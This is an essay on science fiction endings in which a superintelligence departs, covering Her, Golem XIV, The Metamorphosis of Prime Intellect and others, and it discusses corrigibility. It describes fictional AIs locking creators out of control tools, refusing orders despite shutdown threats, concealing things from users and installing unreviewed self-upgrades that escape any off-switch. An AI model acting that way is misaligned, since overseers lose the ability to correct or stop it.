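# Stories that end with a friendly superintelligence leaving

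## What is a departure ending?

In a departure ending, a friendly or harmless superintelligence chooses to stop taking part in human affairs. The machine goes elsewhere, falls silent or turns itself off, and people run their own lives again. Science fiction writers have used the device since the 1930s. Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her*, leaves with the others of her kind. The computer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* stops talking. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, whole civilizations "Sublime", or pass from ordinary matter into other dimensions. In stories by John W. Campbell and Isaac Asimov, machines withdraw for humanity's own good.

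Part of the appeal of a departure ending is practical. If a friendly machine can plan, build and cure better than anyone alive, the human characters have nothing decisive to do. The machine could get them out of any trouble, and readers will wonder why it doesn't. A hostile machine doesn't create this problem, because it causes the trouble. Kanta Dihal, a researcher in a Cambridge project on stories about AI, makes the point about Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid his robots to harm people or let them come to harm, and otherwise make them obey. "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" she says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*.

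Asimov once came close to writing that story. In "The Evitable Conflict", which closes *I, Robot*, benevolent Machines manage the world economy. The head of the world government notices small faults in it, interviews the regional chiefs, and learns at the end that the faults don't matter because the Machines know what they are doing. The reviewer at Asimov Reviews calls the story weak ("There's no action, there's no movement") and complains of ennui and helplessness. That is one reader's taste, but the complaint fits the story, because nothing the investigator finds out could change anything. The TV Tropes page on *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel by the programmer Roger Williams, has an epigraph that expresses the same worry. It lists what the best possible future will lack, from war to shame, and ends with "and nothing to do."

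A departure ending lets the author use a superintelligence to solve problems the human characters can't, then leave those characters in charge of their world. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer called Mike runs a lunar colony's revolution against Earth and is gone by the time the colony has won. Bernardo's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress by Robert A. Heinlein* (2022) calls Mike a deus ex machina, after the god whom Greek dramatists lowered onto the stage to resolve a plot. Shmoop's study guide *What's Up With the Ending?* points out that Mike's disappearance saves Heinlein from having to explain how the colonists could live freely with a nearly omnipotent computer running their infrastructure.

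Williams thinks a helpful machine would make life dull as well as plots. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on his own novel, he recalls card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He argues that happiness comes from doing things that change us, and that a machine that hands us every result takes that away. He may be right, but the fact that a helpful machine makes a plot dull is poor evidence that it would do the same to a life.

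### Friendly manners and alignment

Terms from the study of AI risk fit these stories well. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An aligned AI reliably acts on the interests and considered wishes of the people it serves. Their considered wishes are roughly what they would want after thinking it over with the facts in front of them. An indifferent AI neither wishes people harm nor gives weight to their welfare. The stock example is a machine whose job is to make paperclips. In Literary Hub's *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, it might use the whole universe as "fodder", including people, since they are made of usable material.

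An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final aim, such as gaining resources or keeping one's aims unchanged. Whether a machine is built to make paperclips or to keep patients healthy, it will do better if it has more computers and nobody changes its aim. Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct, redirect or shut it down. It doesn't arise by default, because a system achieves nothing once it is switched off, so almost any aim gives a capable system some reason to resist shutdown.

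None of these terms describes how pleasant a system is to deal with. "Friendly in manner" describes a system's tone and conduct towards the people it is dealing with, whereas "aligned" is a much larger claim about what the system would do across all sorts of situations, including when nobody is watching and when people want incompatible things.

Heinlein's Mike is friendly to the conspirators he talks to but dangerous to their enemies. Bernardo describes him as wanting only fun and companionship, and he joins the revolution to exercise his sense of humour. He is childlike, with great knowledge but no real understanding of human beings. Most readers like him a great deal, and the three conspirators have every reason to, but he also turns off the air in the colonial government's stronghold, killing or incapacitating the Warden and his guards.

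The computer in Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is a harder case, since its maker, Lawrence, did try to build in concern for people. Prime Intellect runs on Asimov's Laws. It gains the power to rearrange matter, abolishes death, and grants people nearly everything they ask for. It has also locked Lawrence out of its debugging tool, so for six centuries he has been able to observe it but not change it. And it has shut down some four hundred inhabited worlds, because aliens might someday learn to do to humans what it has done to them, and Lawrence's definition of "human" left aliens out. Lawrence objected but could not stop it. In the vocabulary above, Prime Intellect pursues instrumental goals (growth, control, the protection of its existing aims) and is not corrigible, all out of devotion to the people it serves.

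The farewell scene in a departure ending mostly shows the machine's manner. A machine that says goodbye tenderly may care about the people it leaves, or it may be indifferent and have no reason to be rude. The scene looks the same in both cases, so readers have to judge whether the machine cares by what it does before it goes and the state in which it leaves things.

### Silence, exit and shutdown

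In the simplest departure ending, the superintelligence goes silent without explanation. Late in the war in Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, bombs from Earth cut Mike off from parts of himself. Mannie, the technician who first befriended him, repairs what he can afterwards, and the machine works as an ordinary computer, but Mike no longer responds. In Shmoop's summary, Mannie guesses that Mike may have fallen below the capacity that awareness needs, be wandering somewhere in the circuitry, or have had his memories scattered through the system. Mannie will say for certain only that Mike is "just lost".

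On the plain reading, Mike doesn't choose anything. In a 1966 review of the novel, the critic Algis Budrys suggested that Mike might instead have been manipulating the humans all along to improve his own situation, which would explain why he stops talking to them once the revolution has succeeded. Heinlein's text allows this reading but does little to encourage it.

Ian McDonald's *River of Gods* (2004) has the second form, an exit to another universe. It is set in 2047, in an India that has split into rival states, where artificial intelligences called "aeais" live in the global network. The law bans any aeai able to pass for human, and officers known as Krishna Cops hunt down and destroy those that break it. The Generation Three aeais are above the legal limit, and Mark Teppo, reviewing the book in Strange Horizons, puts them at more than twenty thousand times the human baseline. They want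 their own salvation, in Teppo's account, and they aren't trying to conquer anyone. Out of curiosity about a life it didn't invent, one of them shows a journalist a childhood she has suppressed. A power company is trying to draw energy from other universes, with a secretive investment firm behind its particle collider, and this project gives the aeais a way to leave for a universe where no one is hunting them.

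Shutdown is the third form, and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is an odd example because two people bring it about by talking to the machine. For each of the Laws, Prime Intellect computes an "Action Potential", which is the impact, under that Law, of doing something divided by the impact of not doing it. When an Action Potential drops below one, the machine has to act. Caroline, who has hated her immortal life for almost six hundred years, reaches Lawrence's island and finds that he can display the Action Potential for reversing "the Change", the event that put everyone under Prime Intellect's care. The display shows 4.6 when she arrives.

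She starts to dispute the number. She tells Prime Intellect that she hasn't considered herself human since the Change, because a human needs something to fight and work for, and the number falls to 3.8. She brings up the people who are having their brains' pleasure centres stimulated endlessly and will never deal with anyone again. More will follow them every century, she says, and the number falls to 2.8. When she says that, given eternity, everybody will end up that way, it drops to 1.4. She concludes that the Change will have caused far more death than it prevented, and the number settles at 1.12. Lawrence weeps, then says he agrees with her, which brings it to 1.002. Then he asks Prime Intellect to begin stimulating his own pleasure centre, and it falls to 0.999.

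At that point the Laws require Prime Intellect to undo the Change, but Lawrence has already warned Caroline that it can't, because there aren't enough resources to put everyone back. Prime Intellect can neither meet this obligation nor drop it, and the conflict crashes its topmost copy, which no other copy can restart. The island vanishes, and Lawrence and Caroline wake up young and naked on an Earth with nobody else on it.

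Prime Intellect doesn't decide to leave, and on the plain reading neither does Mike. Of these three novels, only McDonald's has machines that clearly leave by choice, as the strict definition requires. The other two are similar in that the characters also end up in a world without the machine, but the writer doesn't have to explain why a mind that cared about people would leave them. A machine that switches itself off for people's sake is different from one that breaks, and much stranger.

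### Three questions for every case

These endings differ in whose interest leaving serves, what the AI leaves in place, and whether it can come back.

McDonald's aeais leave in order to survive. Why Mike disappears is less clear. If a bomb destroyed him, nobody intended his loss, yet it is very convenient for the surviving conspirators. Shmoop points out that the evidence disappears with him: the money the revolutionaries skimmed, and the fact that Adam Selene, their heroic leader, was only Mike playing a part. Caroline and Lawrence alone decide Prime Intellect's fate, with Lawrence giving in to what Caroline wants. Humans by then outnumber the combined populations of four hundred alien worlds, and none of the others has a say. Lawrence thinks the most likely result is that everything will lock up and nothing will ever happen again. An ending can restore human self-government even when two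 humans impose it on everyone else.

What the machines leave behind varies even more. Mike's colony loses him as a person but keeps a working computer. Luna has its independence, and its new government is free to make its own mistakes, such as ignoring the advice of the professor who designed the revolution. McDonald's humans keep their lesser aeais, a police force for killing the greater ones, and presumably the knowledge of how greater ones come about. Prime Intellect leaves a planet with no tools. Lawrence and Caroline set off on foot for the Ozarks and try to restart the human race with their own children. Before she dies, Caroline tells her eldest daughter what happened and swears her to secrecy. Readers who find that ending hopeful are overlooking the many people who are gone.

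Whether the machine could return is the question these stories cover least, perhaps because a farewell loses its force if the machine might come back. McDonald's novel depends on things passing between universes, and they could presumably pass in both directions. Mike's silence isn't permanent either. A contributor to EnderW24's message-board thread on *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress* wondered whether the professor had put Mike into hibernation for strategic reasons, but dropped the theory after remembering that Mike returns "in some form" in a later Heinlein novel, *The Cat Who Walks Through Walls*.

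Williams goes furthest, imagining that Prime Intellect never left. He explains in *So what happend to the Transmigration?* that his unfinished sequel assumes everyone wakes up back inside Prime Intellect's world. According to his essay on the novel, the crash would then have been the machine adjusting to needs it had misjudged. It would have arranged the empty Earth, with its cold nights and real deaths, because people turn out to need a world where staying alive takes work. The two people living in its apparent absence would have no way of finding out that it was still there.

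## Why does Samantha leave in Her?

In Spike Jonze's film *Her*, Samantha is a computer operating system in love with the man who bought her. One afternoon she tells him that she and all the other systems like her are leaving. Nobody is hunting her and nothing in her has broken. Unlike Heinlein's Mike, she explains why before she goes. Her explanation is beautiful, but the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who admired the film, doesn't believe it.

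### From email to love

In *Her* (Jonze, 2011), Theodore Twombly lives in a comfortable near-future Los Angeles, writes personal letters on behalf of strangers, and keeps putting off signing his divorce papers. He buys OS One after seeing it advertised as "a consciousness" as well as an operating system. The installer asks whether he is social, whether he wants a male or female voice, and how he gets on with his mother, then cuts off his answer. The operating system then greets him in a young woman's voice. When he asks her name, she reads a whole book of baby names in two hundredths of a second and picks Samantha.

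Samantha starts as Theodore's personal assistant. She goes through several thousand emails about an old job and finds 86 funny enough to keep. She proofreads his letters, reminds him of meetings and tells him when his divorce lawyer has emailed. She also begins to want things. While watching a family with Theodore on a promenade, she imagines walking beside him in a body, with weight and an itch on its back, and she tells him she is "becoming much more than what they programmed". Later she worries that her feelings might be just programming. Theodore says she feels real to him, and that night they become lovers by voice alone.

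For a while, Samantha's lack of a body troubles both her and Theodore. She finds a volunteer, Isabella, to act as her body during sex. The evening goes badly, and afterwards Theodore picks a fight about why she sighs when she doesn't need oxygen. After the quarrel, Samantha decides not to try to be anything other than what she is. On a trip to Catalina Island, she tells their friends that she now loves having no body, because she can be everywhere at once and isn't stuck inside something that is bound to die. The friends laugh awkwardly. From then on, she is proudest of things Theodore can't share.

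### Watts, the upgrade and 8,316 others

In a snowbound cabin, Samantha introduces Theodore to an artificial version of Alan Watts, a philosopher who popularized Buddhist thought in the West and died in the 1970s. A group of operating systems in Northern California created this "hyper-intelligent" version using his writings. The article *"Disembedded Buddhism" in a Techno-Global Cosmology* and the Wikipedia synopsis reprinted in Complexity Explorer's *Life with AIs* both count Samantha among its makers, but in the screenplay other systems built it and she has only just met it.

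Watts and Samantha are holding a few dozen conversations at once about feelings so new that no words exist for them. She tells Theodore that she is changing faster and finds it unsettling. Watts has told her that nobody stays the same from one moment to the next, and that trying to is too painful. When she then asks whether Theodore minds if she and Watts continue without words, he says he was going for a walk anyway.

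Some time later, Theodore tries to call Samantha from work and gets the message "Operating System Not Found". He runs through the streets and has reached the subway steps when she calls. She and a group of other systems had shut down to install an upgrade they wrote themselves, which lets them stop using matter as their "processing platform". She had sent him an email about it. Theodore asks whether she talks to anyone else while she talks to him. She is talking to 8,316 others at that moment, and she is in love with 641. *This Endless Space between the Words* (Jollimore, 2015), a philosopher's study of the film, gives the same two figures. Theodore's question covers people, operating systems "or anything", so the 8,316 aren't all human. She says the other loves began in the last few weeks and that she can't stop them.

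At their last meeting, Samantha is talking only to Theodore. She tells him that all the operating systems are leaving. When he asks why, she compares their life together to a book she deeply loves, which she is reading so slowly that the gaps between the words are almost infinite. She now finds herself in those gaps, in a place outside the physical world. "I can't live in your book anymore," she says. She can't explain where she is going, but she tells him to come and find her if he ever gets there.

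Theodore's neighbour Amy has also lost her operating system, a friend called Ellie. Theodore, who writes personal letters for other people for a living, dictates one of his own to his ex-wife, Catherine. He apologizes for what he put on her and thanks her for helping to make him who he is. He and Amy then go up to the roof and watch the sun rise, her head on his shoulder.

### A breakup, according to Jonze

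Jonze has avoided explaining the ending. In a public conversation with the art dealer Jeffrey Deitch, reported by Complex (2013), he left open whether it was happy or sad and whether it held a lesson about technology. In GBH's *Spike Jonze Opens His Heart for Her* (2013), he says that some people find the film romantic and others find it sad, creepy or hopeful, and that he likes hearing all these reactions because he had contradictory things in mind himself.

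He is much firmer about what kind of film it is. He calls it "a relationship movie" in FilmLinc Daily's *Spike Jonze on "Her" Femininity and His Vision of the Future* (2013), where he says he tried to write both characters from the wants, needs and fears that people bring to a relationship. The Ringer's *How Prophetic Was 'Her'?* (2023) reports that he told The New York Times the film wasn't about whether technology brings people closer or drives them apart. He told the broadcaster Emily Maitlis much the same, and Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know 'Her' Is NOT About Technology* asks whether insisting on this is a little naive.

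On Jonze's account, Samantha's exit makes sense as a breakup, which would also explain why she doesn't spare Theodore a little of her time. Theodore has been unable to let go of Catherine, and he tells Samantha early on that he hasn't signed the divorce papers because he likes being married. The Amherst Student's *Thinking "Her" Questioning Modern Relationships* (2015) argues that relationships in the film fail because people resist change, which Watts also warns against. Samantha changes, Theodore tries to hold on ("But you're mine"), and by the last scene he has learned to love someone without keeping her.

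The breakup reading doesn't explain why all the other operating systems leave at the same time as Samantha. They had very different relationships with their users. Amy's system, Ellie, was her friend rather than her lover, and the design blog Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the film mentions a man whose system keeps turning down his advances. The cause is therefore more likely to be something the systems have in common than something that went wrong between Samantha and Theodore.

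People have also treated the ending as a forecast. The Ringer quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who told the BBC in 2023 that he expected AI to leave people as it does in *Her*. Anyone who uses the ending this way needs Samantha's reason for leaving to be plausible for a real AI, not just a good metaphor for divorce.

### Could she have kept in touch?

Kurzweil thinks Samantha grows too fast, since he expects a human-level AI to double in capability about once a year and the film seems to cover a year or less. But if she really has grown that much, he argues, the ending makes even less sense, because she could keep Theodore company with "a trivial portion of her capacity". He also points out that she began as an assistant and something of a therapist, and that Theodore and Amy still need both.

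We can roughly estimate the trivial portion. If Samantha divides her attention equally among Theodore and the 8,316 others, he gets 1/8,317 of it, or about 0.012%, which is equivalent to about ten seconds of a 24-hour day. If her capacity then doubles ten times, while a chat with Theodore takes no more effort than before, his share falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 0.000012%, or about a hundredth of a second per day. At Kurzweil's pace the ten doublings would take a decade, though Samantha seems to need only months. Both percentages are probably too high, because an equal split ignores everything she does besides talking, and her wordless sessions with Watts must take more effort than hearing about Theodore's day.

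So the effort can't be what stops her. Her own speech complains of slowness instead. If she thinks much faster than Theodore talks, she may wait what feels like years for him to finish a sentence. A human would find that unbearable because they would have to sit through the wait. Samantha can carry on thousands of other conversations in the meantime, much as people with full lives have happily played chess by post.

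Samantha can reach Theodore from the new place for at least one conversation. While talking to him, she describes it as where she already is ("this is where I am now"), and she says she can still feel him. She might lose contact later, but Jonze never says so.

A review in The New Atlantis offers a better defence of her "can't", arguing that she would have to pretend to be something she isn't to continue with Theodore. Talking to him may take her very little effort, but keeping up the Samantha he fell in love with, who giggles at his jokes and worries about not having a body, could be a kind of lie. After Watts's advice about the pain of trying to stay the same, she might find that lie painful. But this seems to me to explain only why she would stop being his girlfriend, not why she would leave completely. She could still write to him as whatever she has become, or promise to answer in an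 emergency, but neither possibility comes up.

Jollimore has the best reply to Kurzweil's arithmetic, which is that lovers care about their share of a partner's attention at least as much as the absolute amount. Many people happily love a partner of modest abilities, but they expect a large part of whatever that partner has. He compares Samantha's offer to that of a spouse with a superhuman sex drive who promises to satisfy you and many other people. Few people who want fidelity would accept. He also doubts that her attention to Theodore could be an ordinary lover's attention with much more added. Human love feels as it does partly because one person fills so much of the lover's mind, and nobody can fill much of Samantha's.

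Jollimore's argument is strong against the romance but weaker against contact of any kind, because people don't expect a friend or a doctor to think mostly about them. It is also Theodore's complaint rather than Samantha's. She thinks her love for him has grown with the number of people she loves, so his getting only a tiny share of her can't be why she leaves. If 0.012% of her isn't enough for him, he could turn it down himself, but she never gives him that choice.

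### No copies and no refund

In *Her Isn't Realistic*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the systems are software, yet they refuse to leave copies with their users. One copy of Samantha could leave while another stayed in Los Angeles and kept handling Theodore's email.

A copy of Samantha would solve part of the problem. Jollimore argues that people love a particular individual, not a set of qualities. He borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Grau, in which a dog's owners plan to clone her so that they won't have to miss her. Theodore might not accept a second Samantha as a replacement, just as someone who loved the original dog wouldn't accept the clone. But the copy could still handle his email and give him much of the comfort Samantha did. The copy's own wishes are a harder problem. A Samantha from before the upgrade would presumably want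 to be with Theodore, as the original did then. But she might outgrow him in a few months and leave too, and preventing that would mean creating a person and stunting her growth.

Hanson also objects that the systems barely affect the economy. Theodore pays a small sum for a mind more powerful than most human ones and uses it mainly for chatting, while his job and his friends' jobs carry on as before. Hanson compares this to a world where drug stores sell nuclear weapons for a dollar, a few children use them to dig a fun cave, and then someone mislays all the weapons. The screenplay supports this objection. Samantha corrects Theodore's letters and rewrites phrases in some of them, then chooses the best, arranges them as a book and sells it to a publisher. A firm with hundreds of letter writers would surely notice that a cheap program could do that.

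Jonze mostly keeps the systems in people's private lives, so their departure causes heartbreak but little practical disruption. The quiet sunrise at the end depends on this. If the systems had taken over offices, hospitals and power grids in the months before they left, Theodore and Amy would be looking out at a city in serious trouble. Even Theodore's computer still works. When he dictates his letter to Catherine, the flat "text voice" he used before he bought OS One answers him.

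Sci-fi Interfaces judges Samantha as a product and considers her a failure because she fell in love with her user and then abandoned him. It compares her to a self-driving car that decides it is happiest driving and leaves you because you sometimes need to stop and eat, in which case you would want your money back. It suggests that the makers gave an operating system far more general intelligence than the work required, which was unkind to the system and bad for the customer. The New Atlantis makes a similar point, that Samantha really has outgrown her programming unless the company had "an unusual business model".

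The same blog gives the obvious answer, which is that if Samantha is a conscious person, she should be free to choose whom she loves and what she does, and a company that sells people like her is in the slave trade. I can't see how to reject that on the film's own terms, and if it's right, the refund argument fails. But a right to leave only means that nobody may stop her. A doctor has every right to quit and move abroad, but patients would still think badly of one who told them on the way to the airport. Samantha similarly tells Theodore on the afternoon she leaves, and he wakes up alone in the dark.

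### Who wins when the machines go?

Some critics find Samantha's exit suspiciously convenient for the humans. Malcolm (2019), in *Anti-Humanist Critiques of "Her"*, argues that the film presents her as a familiar kind of woman, who does Theodore's secretarial work and laughs at his jokes, and that her disappearance keeps humans dominant. He quotes another critic, Nguyen, who treats the letter to Catherine as the culmination of everything Theodore has learned from Samantha. Samantha leaves after improving Theodore, and the film ends with him.

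Regmi Sharma (2026), in *From Natural Selection to Digital Transcendence*, sees the machines as the winners. On this view, a superior intelligence has no obligation to share authority with people, just as people have not shared it with other animals. Regmi Sharma writes that most stories about runaway machine intelligence imagine a partnership, whereas *Her* "imagines abandonment".

The two readings are more compatible than they first appear, since the machines go somewhere beyond human reach while the film stays with the people they left. Malcolm's claim that the film gives Samantha no agency of her own is less convincing, because leaving is about the most self-directed thing anyone in it does. He is right that her exit puts humans back at the centre, but it is the centre of each other's lives, as they never lost control of the city. Early in the film Theodore rides in an elevator full of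 people murmuring to their devices, and at the end he sits beside Amy and holds her hand. The New Atlantis doubts that he is any wiser, and describes Amy as only slightly less of an emotional mess than he is.

### Whose good is it for?

Samantha never says that leaving will be good for Theodore, though the film gives some evidence that he depends on her too much or ought to be with a human being. She talks about where she is and who she has become, and asks him to let her go. Kurzweil grants that her exit makes a satisfying ending by freeing Theodore for a "real girl", but that benefit is a result of Jonze's plotting rather than her motive.

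Samantha leaves for the sake of her own growth. That's a respectable motive, and people often leave those they love for it. But it doesn't make her aligned, because she serves Theodore's wishes only while they agree with her own. She sends his letters to a publisher in his name without asking him, and he is delighted because she has guessed correctly what he would want. When she falls in love with hundreds of others, she keeps it from him for weeks because she doesn't know how to tell him. Jollimore isn't persuaded that she feels anything, but even if her affection is sincere, it doesn't give Theodore any say in what she does, including whether she leaves.

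The systems write their own upgrade, and nobody else in the story reviews or approves it. Once they no longer run on matter, neither their owners nor Elements Software, the company that sold them, has a machine to switch off. This would worry the audience in a film about a hostile AI, but Her mentions it only in a line or two of a phone call about something else. The upgrade does no harm, because the systems go to a place that takes nothing from people. Samantha doesn't have to choose between her growth and Theodore's safety, so the film doesn't show which she would have chosen.

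## Why does Lem's Golem XIV fall silent?

The supercomputer in *Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, says goodbye in a lecture about intelligence and the universe, but its audience doesn't notice. That night it stops responding. Many years later, one of the scientists who knew it best is still trying to work out what happened. Samantha in *Her*, by contrast, tells Theodore that she is leaving and tries to explain why.

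### A book by invented scholars

Stanisław Bereś's *Potwór z Massachusetts* ("The Monster from Massachusetts," 2015) traces the first version of *Golem XIV* to 1973, when it appeared in *Wielkość urojona*, a collection of introductions to books that don't exist. It contained a publisher's introduction, instructions for people attending the computer's sessions, the computer's first lecture, and a foreword by a fictional MIT scientist, Irving T. Creve. The full book, published in 1981, added Lecture XLIII and an afterword by Creve's colleague Richard Popp. The English translation, in *Imaginary Magnitude*, includes all of these parts.

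In the 1973 version Golem is still talking, and its silence comes only with the second lecture and the afterword. Readers know Golem only through what it tells its audiences and how Creve and Popp, who both adore it, interpret it. Popp admits that they were very young and thought of themselves as its chosen companions, and that Golem probably knew this and didn't care.

### Strategists who lose interest in war

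The foreword to Lem's *Golem XIV* (2019), a later Polish edition, reads like the history of a government programme that went badly over budget. In it, Creve describes how the Pentagon set out to build a machine that could command American forces better than any general. Engineers develop the designs at night in a federal computer network, simulating one generation after another, because building each in metal would take too long. The later machines have to be educated like children. To keep them loyal, their makers build obedience to the President and the interests of the state into their structure, as evolution builds in the sex drive. The makers reason that people can change their opinions but can't abolish a basic drive by an act of will.

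Professor Eldon Patch warns that this won't hold. He argues that a capable enough computer may cross an "axiological threshold", beyond which it can question any value its makers gave it. If it can't defy an order directly, it may find a way around it. Officials ignore him, and a test machine with impeccable morals seems to prove him wrong.

Then Golem XII assesses the intelligence of the general it is supposed to work with and refuses to cooperate. The authorities dismantle it. Golem XIV takes almost two years to start up, and at a trial session it announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's war doctrine or in America's place in the world. It doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it too. Supermaster, a rival machine built for the army, tells a congressional hearing that geopolitics is nothing compared with ontology, the study of what exists, and that universal disarmament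 is the best guarantee of peace. A general immediately tries to damage it. Creve writes that the United States has spent 276 billion dollars to build a team of philosophers.

Honest Annie, whose name is short for "annihilator", is meant to surpass all the Golems. She takes instruction for nine months, then cuts herself off from the outside world. The Pentagon later lends her and Golem XIV to MIT, where Golem lectures invited scientists while Annie remains silent. She is the only being who seems to fascinate Golem. It tries many times to reach her and gets some results, though never in words, and they seem to disappoint it.

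Bereś explains the public's anger by asking how people would treat a washing machine that recited the hymns of the Rigveda instead of washing. He also points out how little harm this revolt does. The government loses several hundred billion dollars, and the Pentagon loses its strategist. Golem never takes over work that people rely on, so nothing breaks down when it later falls silent.

### One-way barriers

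In Lecture XLIII, Golem describes an "upward abyss of Intelligences" with humans at the bottom and itself a little higher. Zones of silence separate the levels. Golem gives the example of a chimpanzee that has learned sign language. The chimpanzee can see a human as a keeper, a runner or a father, but not as a mathematician or a priest, because it lacks the means to understand what those people do. Golem says a mind can go on learning forever within its own level, so people may learn without limit, "but only in a human way".

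Some contact across a barrier is still possible. A higher mind can contain the lower mind's picture of the world and speak through it, which is how Golem can lecture to humans, though it can't get most of its thoughts across this way. Creve reports that Golem used to "evaporate" in the middle of conversations, when its remarks suddenly became too hard to follow. It has since learned to hold back, as a trained elephant takes care not to hurt people while playing with them. He also senses some indifference in Golem, because it knows it can't convey what it values most.

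A mind that makes a transition upward can't come back, and those below can't find out what became of it. Golem thinks Annie was once like itself, saw the way up and took it without noticing that there was no return. Her thoughts already act directly on matter. Further up, a mind packs its thinking into atomic nuclei until it becomes a star smaller than the moon, and it may end at the edge of a black hole. Golem admits that its knowledge is vague here, and wonders whether such a mind dies or leaves the universe. It suggests that other civilizations have spent millions of years trying this instead of sending people messages.

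Before it falls silent, Golem says it could already have gone higher. It is waiting mainly because there are many routes up and taking one means giving up the rest, and "not so much" because of any obligation to humans.

The barriers don't fully explain why Golem stops talking, because it has been lecturing across one of them with very little effort. According to Creve, Popp thinks Golem gives only a microscopic part of itself to any discussion, which is close to what Kurzweil thought Samantha should have done for Theodore. The rest of the explanation has to be that the transition is irrevocable, which raises Hanson's question about copies again. One Golem could have climbed while another stayed at MIT, and copies would even have let it try several routes. Perhaps copying is impossible, since Golem constantly rebuilds its own circuits and nobody knows their current design, but Popp doesn't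 mention the possibility in his account of the departure.

### What happened at 2:10 a.m.?

Popp's afterword tries to explain the silence from very little evidence. At 2:10 in the morning after the lecture, Golem draws 90% of its permitted power for nine minutes, while Annie uses 40% more than usual. Then consumption in both buildings stops. Specialists wait a month for permission to investigate, then find a worn-out contact and traces of radioactivity among the switching elements. Most conclude that the damage was deliberate. They think the machines didn't need the extra power for whatever they did that night, and used it only to make sure that nobody could repair or revive them.

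Popp never believes the press reports that Golem has killed itself. He says Golem had always maintained the delicate conditions its circuits needed and could have stopped at any time if it wanted to die. He also dismisses as nonsense other people's reports of a glow rising from the building or craft of light landing on the roof.

Another theory is that Golem was breaking down. On this view, its great intellect shortened its life, and its last lecture, which many people found confused and badly constructed, was raving. Popp replies that the lecture makes sense as a farewell. It was also meant partly for Creve, who had been pressing Golem in private, late at night, for its view of the nature of the world, so outsiders had heard only part of the conversation.

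Six months after the silence, a magazine reveals that a group calling itself the Humanity Salvation Squad, or "Hussites", had been trying to destroy both machines. They planned to drive a truck full of dynamite into the Institute's underground parking area. First the truck's brakes jammed, then a radio transmitter failed. Two of the conspirators came down with meningitis, a fire caught their replacements, and finally the dynamite exploded during loading and killed four people. Each accident was worse than the last and happened farther from the Institute. The survivors then turned to an atomic bomb, which was on a truck to Nevada when the driver heard on the radio that Golem was "dead".

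Popp believes that Golem had to leave because it couldn't develop further on this planet for physical reasons. McDonald's aeais flee from people who want to kill them, but Popp doesn't think Golem did. He isn't sure that Golem knew about the plot to kill it, and if it did, he thinks it saw the plot as one more example of how people reacted to its presence. People played a small part in its decision to leave. Golem had compared dealing with them to talking with a child, and had said it was futile to help those who defend themselves against help.

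Popp's reading fits the lecture, in which Golem says that its "cousin" is preparing for further journeys. But he calls his evidence circumstantial, and he has a reason to want the reading to be true, since he and Creve were secretly consoled by the thought that Golem had said goodbye. Even if he is right about the motive, he can't say whether Golem and Annie went on some invisible journey or died on the way up. He also doesn't explain why he finds no dust on the glass in the gallery above Golem when he runs a finger along it on his last visit, although nobody goes there any more and probably nobody sweeps it.

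### Curiosity without love

Golem can be very pleasant when it wants to be, but it tells its audience that it feels none of the emotions it displays. It regards love as one of the ways evolution controls living things, and says that it has none and doesn't want any. Lem's character Creve already knows this in the foreword, where he writes that Golem treats people somewhat as a teacher treats a child, but without a guardian's kindness. People and Golem have only their curiosity in common. Creve is still grateful and attached to Golem, and notices that it seems helpless when anyone shows it affection.

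Golem is not entirely indifferent to people, though. It says it must feel kindness toward its listeners, since it fulfils their wishes "to the limit of harm", and that there can be good will with nobody behind it. In other words, a system can be disposed to treat people well without having feelings about them. Golem also warns people that if they keep filling their surroundings with artificial intelligence, they will become the stupidest part of those surroundings. According to Popp, it considers violence senseless rather than wrong, like using force on a geometry problem. People are safe around Golem as long as it keeps reaching that conclusion.

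Honest Annie is much closer to an indifferent AI in the strict sense. Popp thinks she caused the Hussites' accidents and treated the group as a person treats flies that keep landing on their papers. He says Golem would have blocked them so subtly that they would never have noticed a pattern. Bereś says no one could establish which machine was responsible, so Golem is harmless only if Popp, who is judging a friend's character, is right about it.

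Popp also suspects that the departure spared people a catastrophe, which might have followed if the bomb threat had worked and the government had attacked Annie. He takes the lecture as Golem's assurance that people would not share the fate of the flies. This is the best evidence in the book that leaving was an act of care. But Popp thinks both machines would have left anyway, because they had reached the limit of what they could become on Earth, which would make people's safety a side effect of the machines' own plans.

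The silence causes a worldwide sensation, with government commissions, best-selling books and dozens of bad films. The worst of this dies down after about a year, and the world soon forgets Golem. A handful of people feel orphaned, but many are relieved to be rid of something so superior. Golem never wanted their gratitude, so Lem can leave out the tender farewell that makes Samantha's motives hard to judge.

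### What Lem believed

In comments on the book at Lem.pl, Lem says he shares many of Golem's views about the accidental origin of humanity, though Golem states them with more emphasis and pathos. The idea that organisms exist to pass on their genetic code is also his, and he points out that he published it three years before Richard Dawkins wrote about selfish genes. But he rejects Golem's view that human emotions and the morality of the Gospels are redundant, and unlike Golem, he never seriously recommended that people give up being human to become more intelligent. He calls himself a misanthrope, though less of one than Golem, and compares the book to a projector that magnifies his opinions.

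Lem says the story of Golem's parting from humanity should be taken with tongue in cheek, so it would be a mistake to read the ending as his forecast of what a superintelligence would do.

In interviews that Bereś quotes, Lem says that Golem XIV took more effort than any of his other books because he had to give the impression of a mind greater than his own. He compares himself to a banknote forger, who can make a convincing note without believing it is real. Where matters were unclear to him, he made them disappear by sleight of hand. He also faked Golem's certainty, since his own views became hazy at the edges.

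The book's structure helps Lem pass off his own writing as a superintelligence's. Golem has given at least forty-three lectures, but readers get only two. Creve explains that most of what Golem says is too technical to publish or beyond anyone alive. Annie, who is supposed to be even cleverer, says nothing. The theory of levels gives a serious reason why a much higher mind would be incomprehensible, but it also excuses Lem from writing one. He may have believed in something like the barriers, but the silence of the minds above them would have been just as useful to him if he didn't.

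### Could a machine rewrite itself into idleness?

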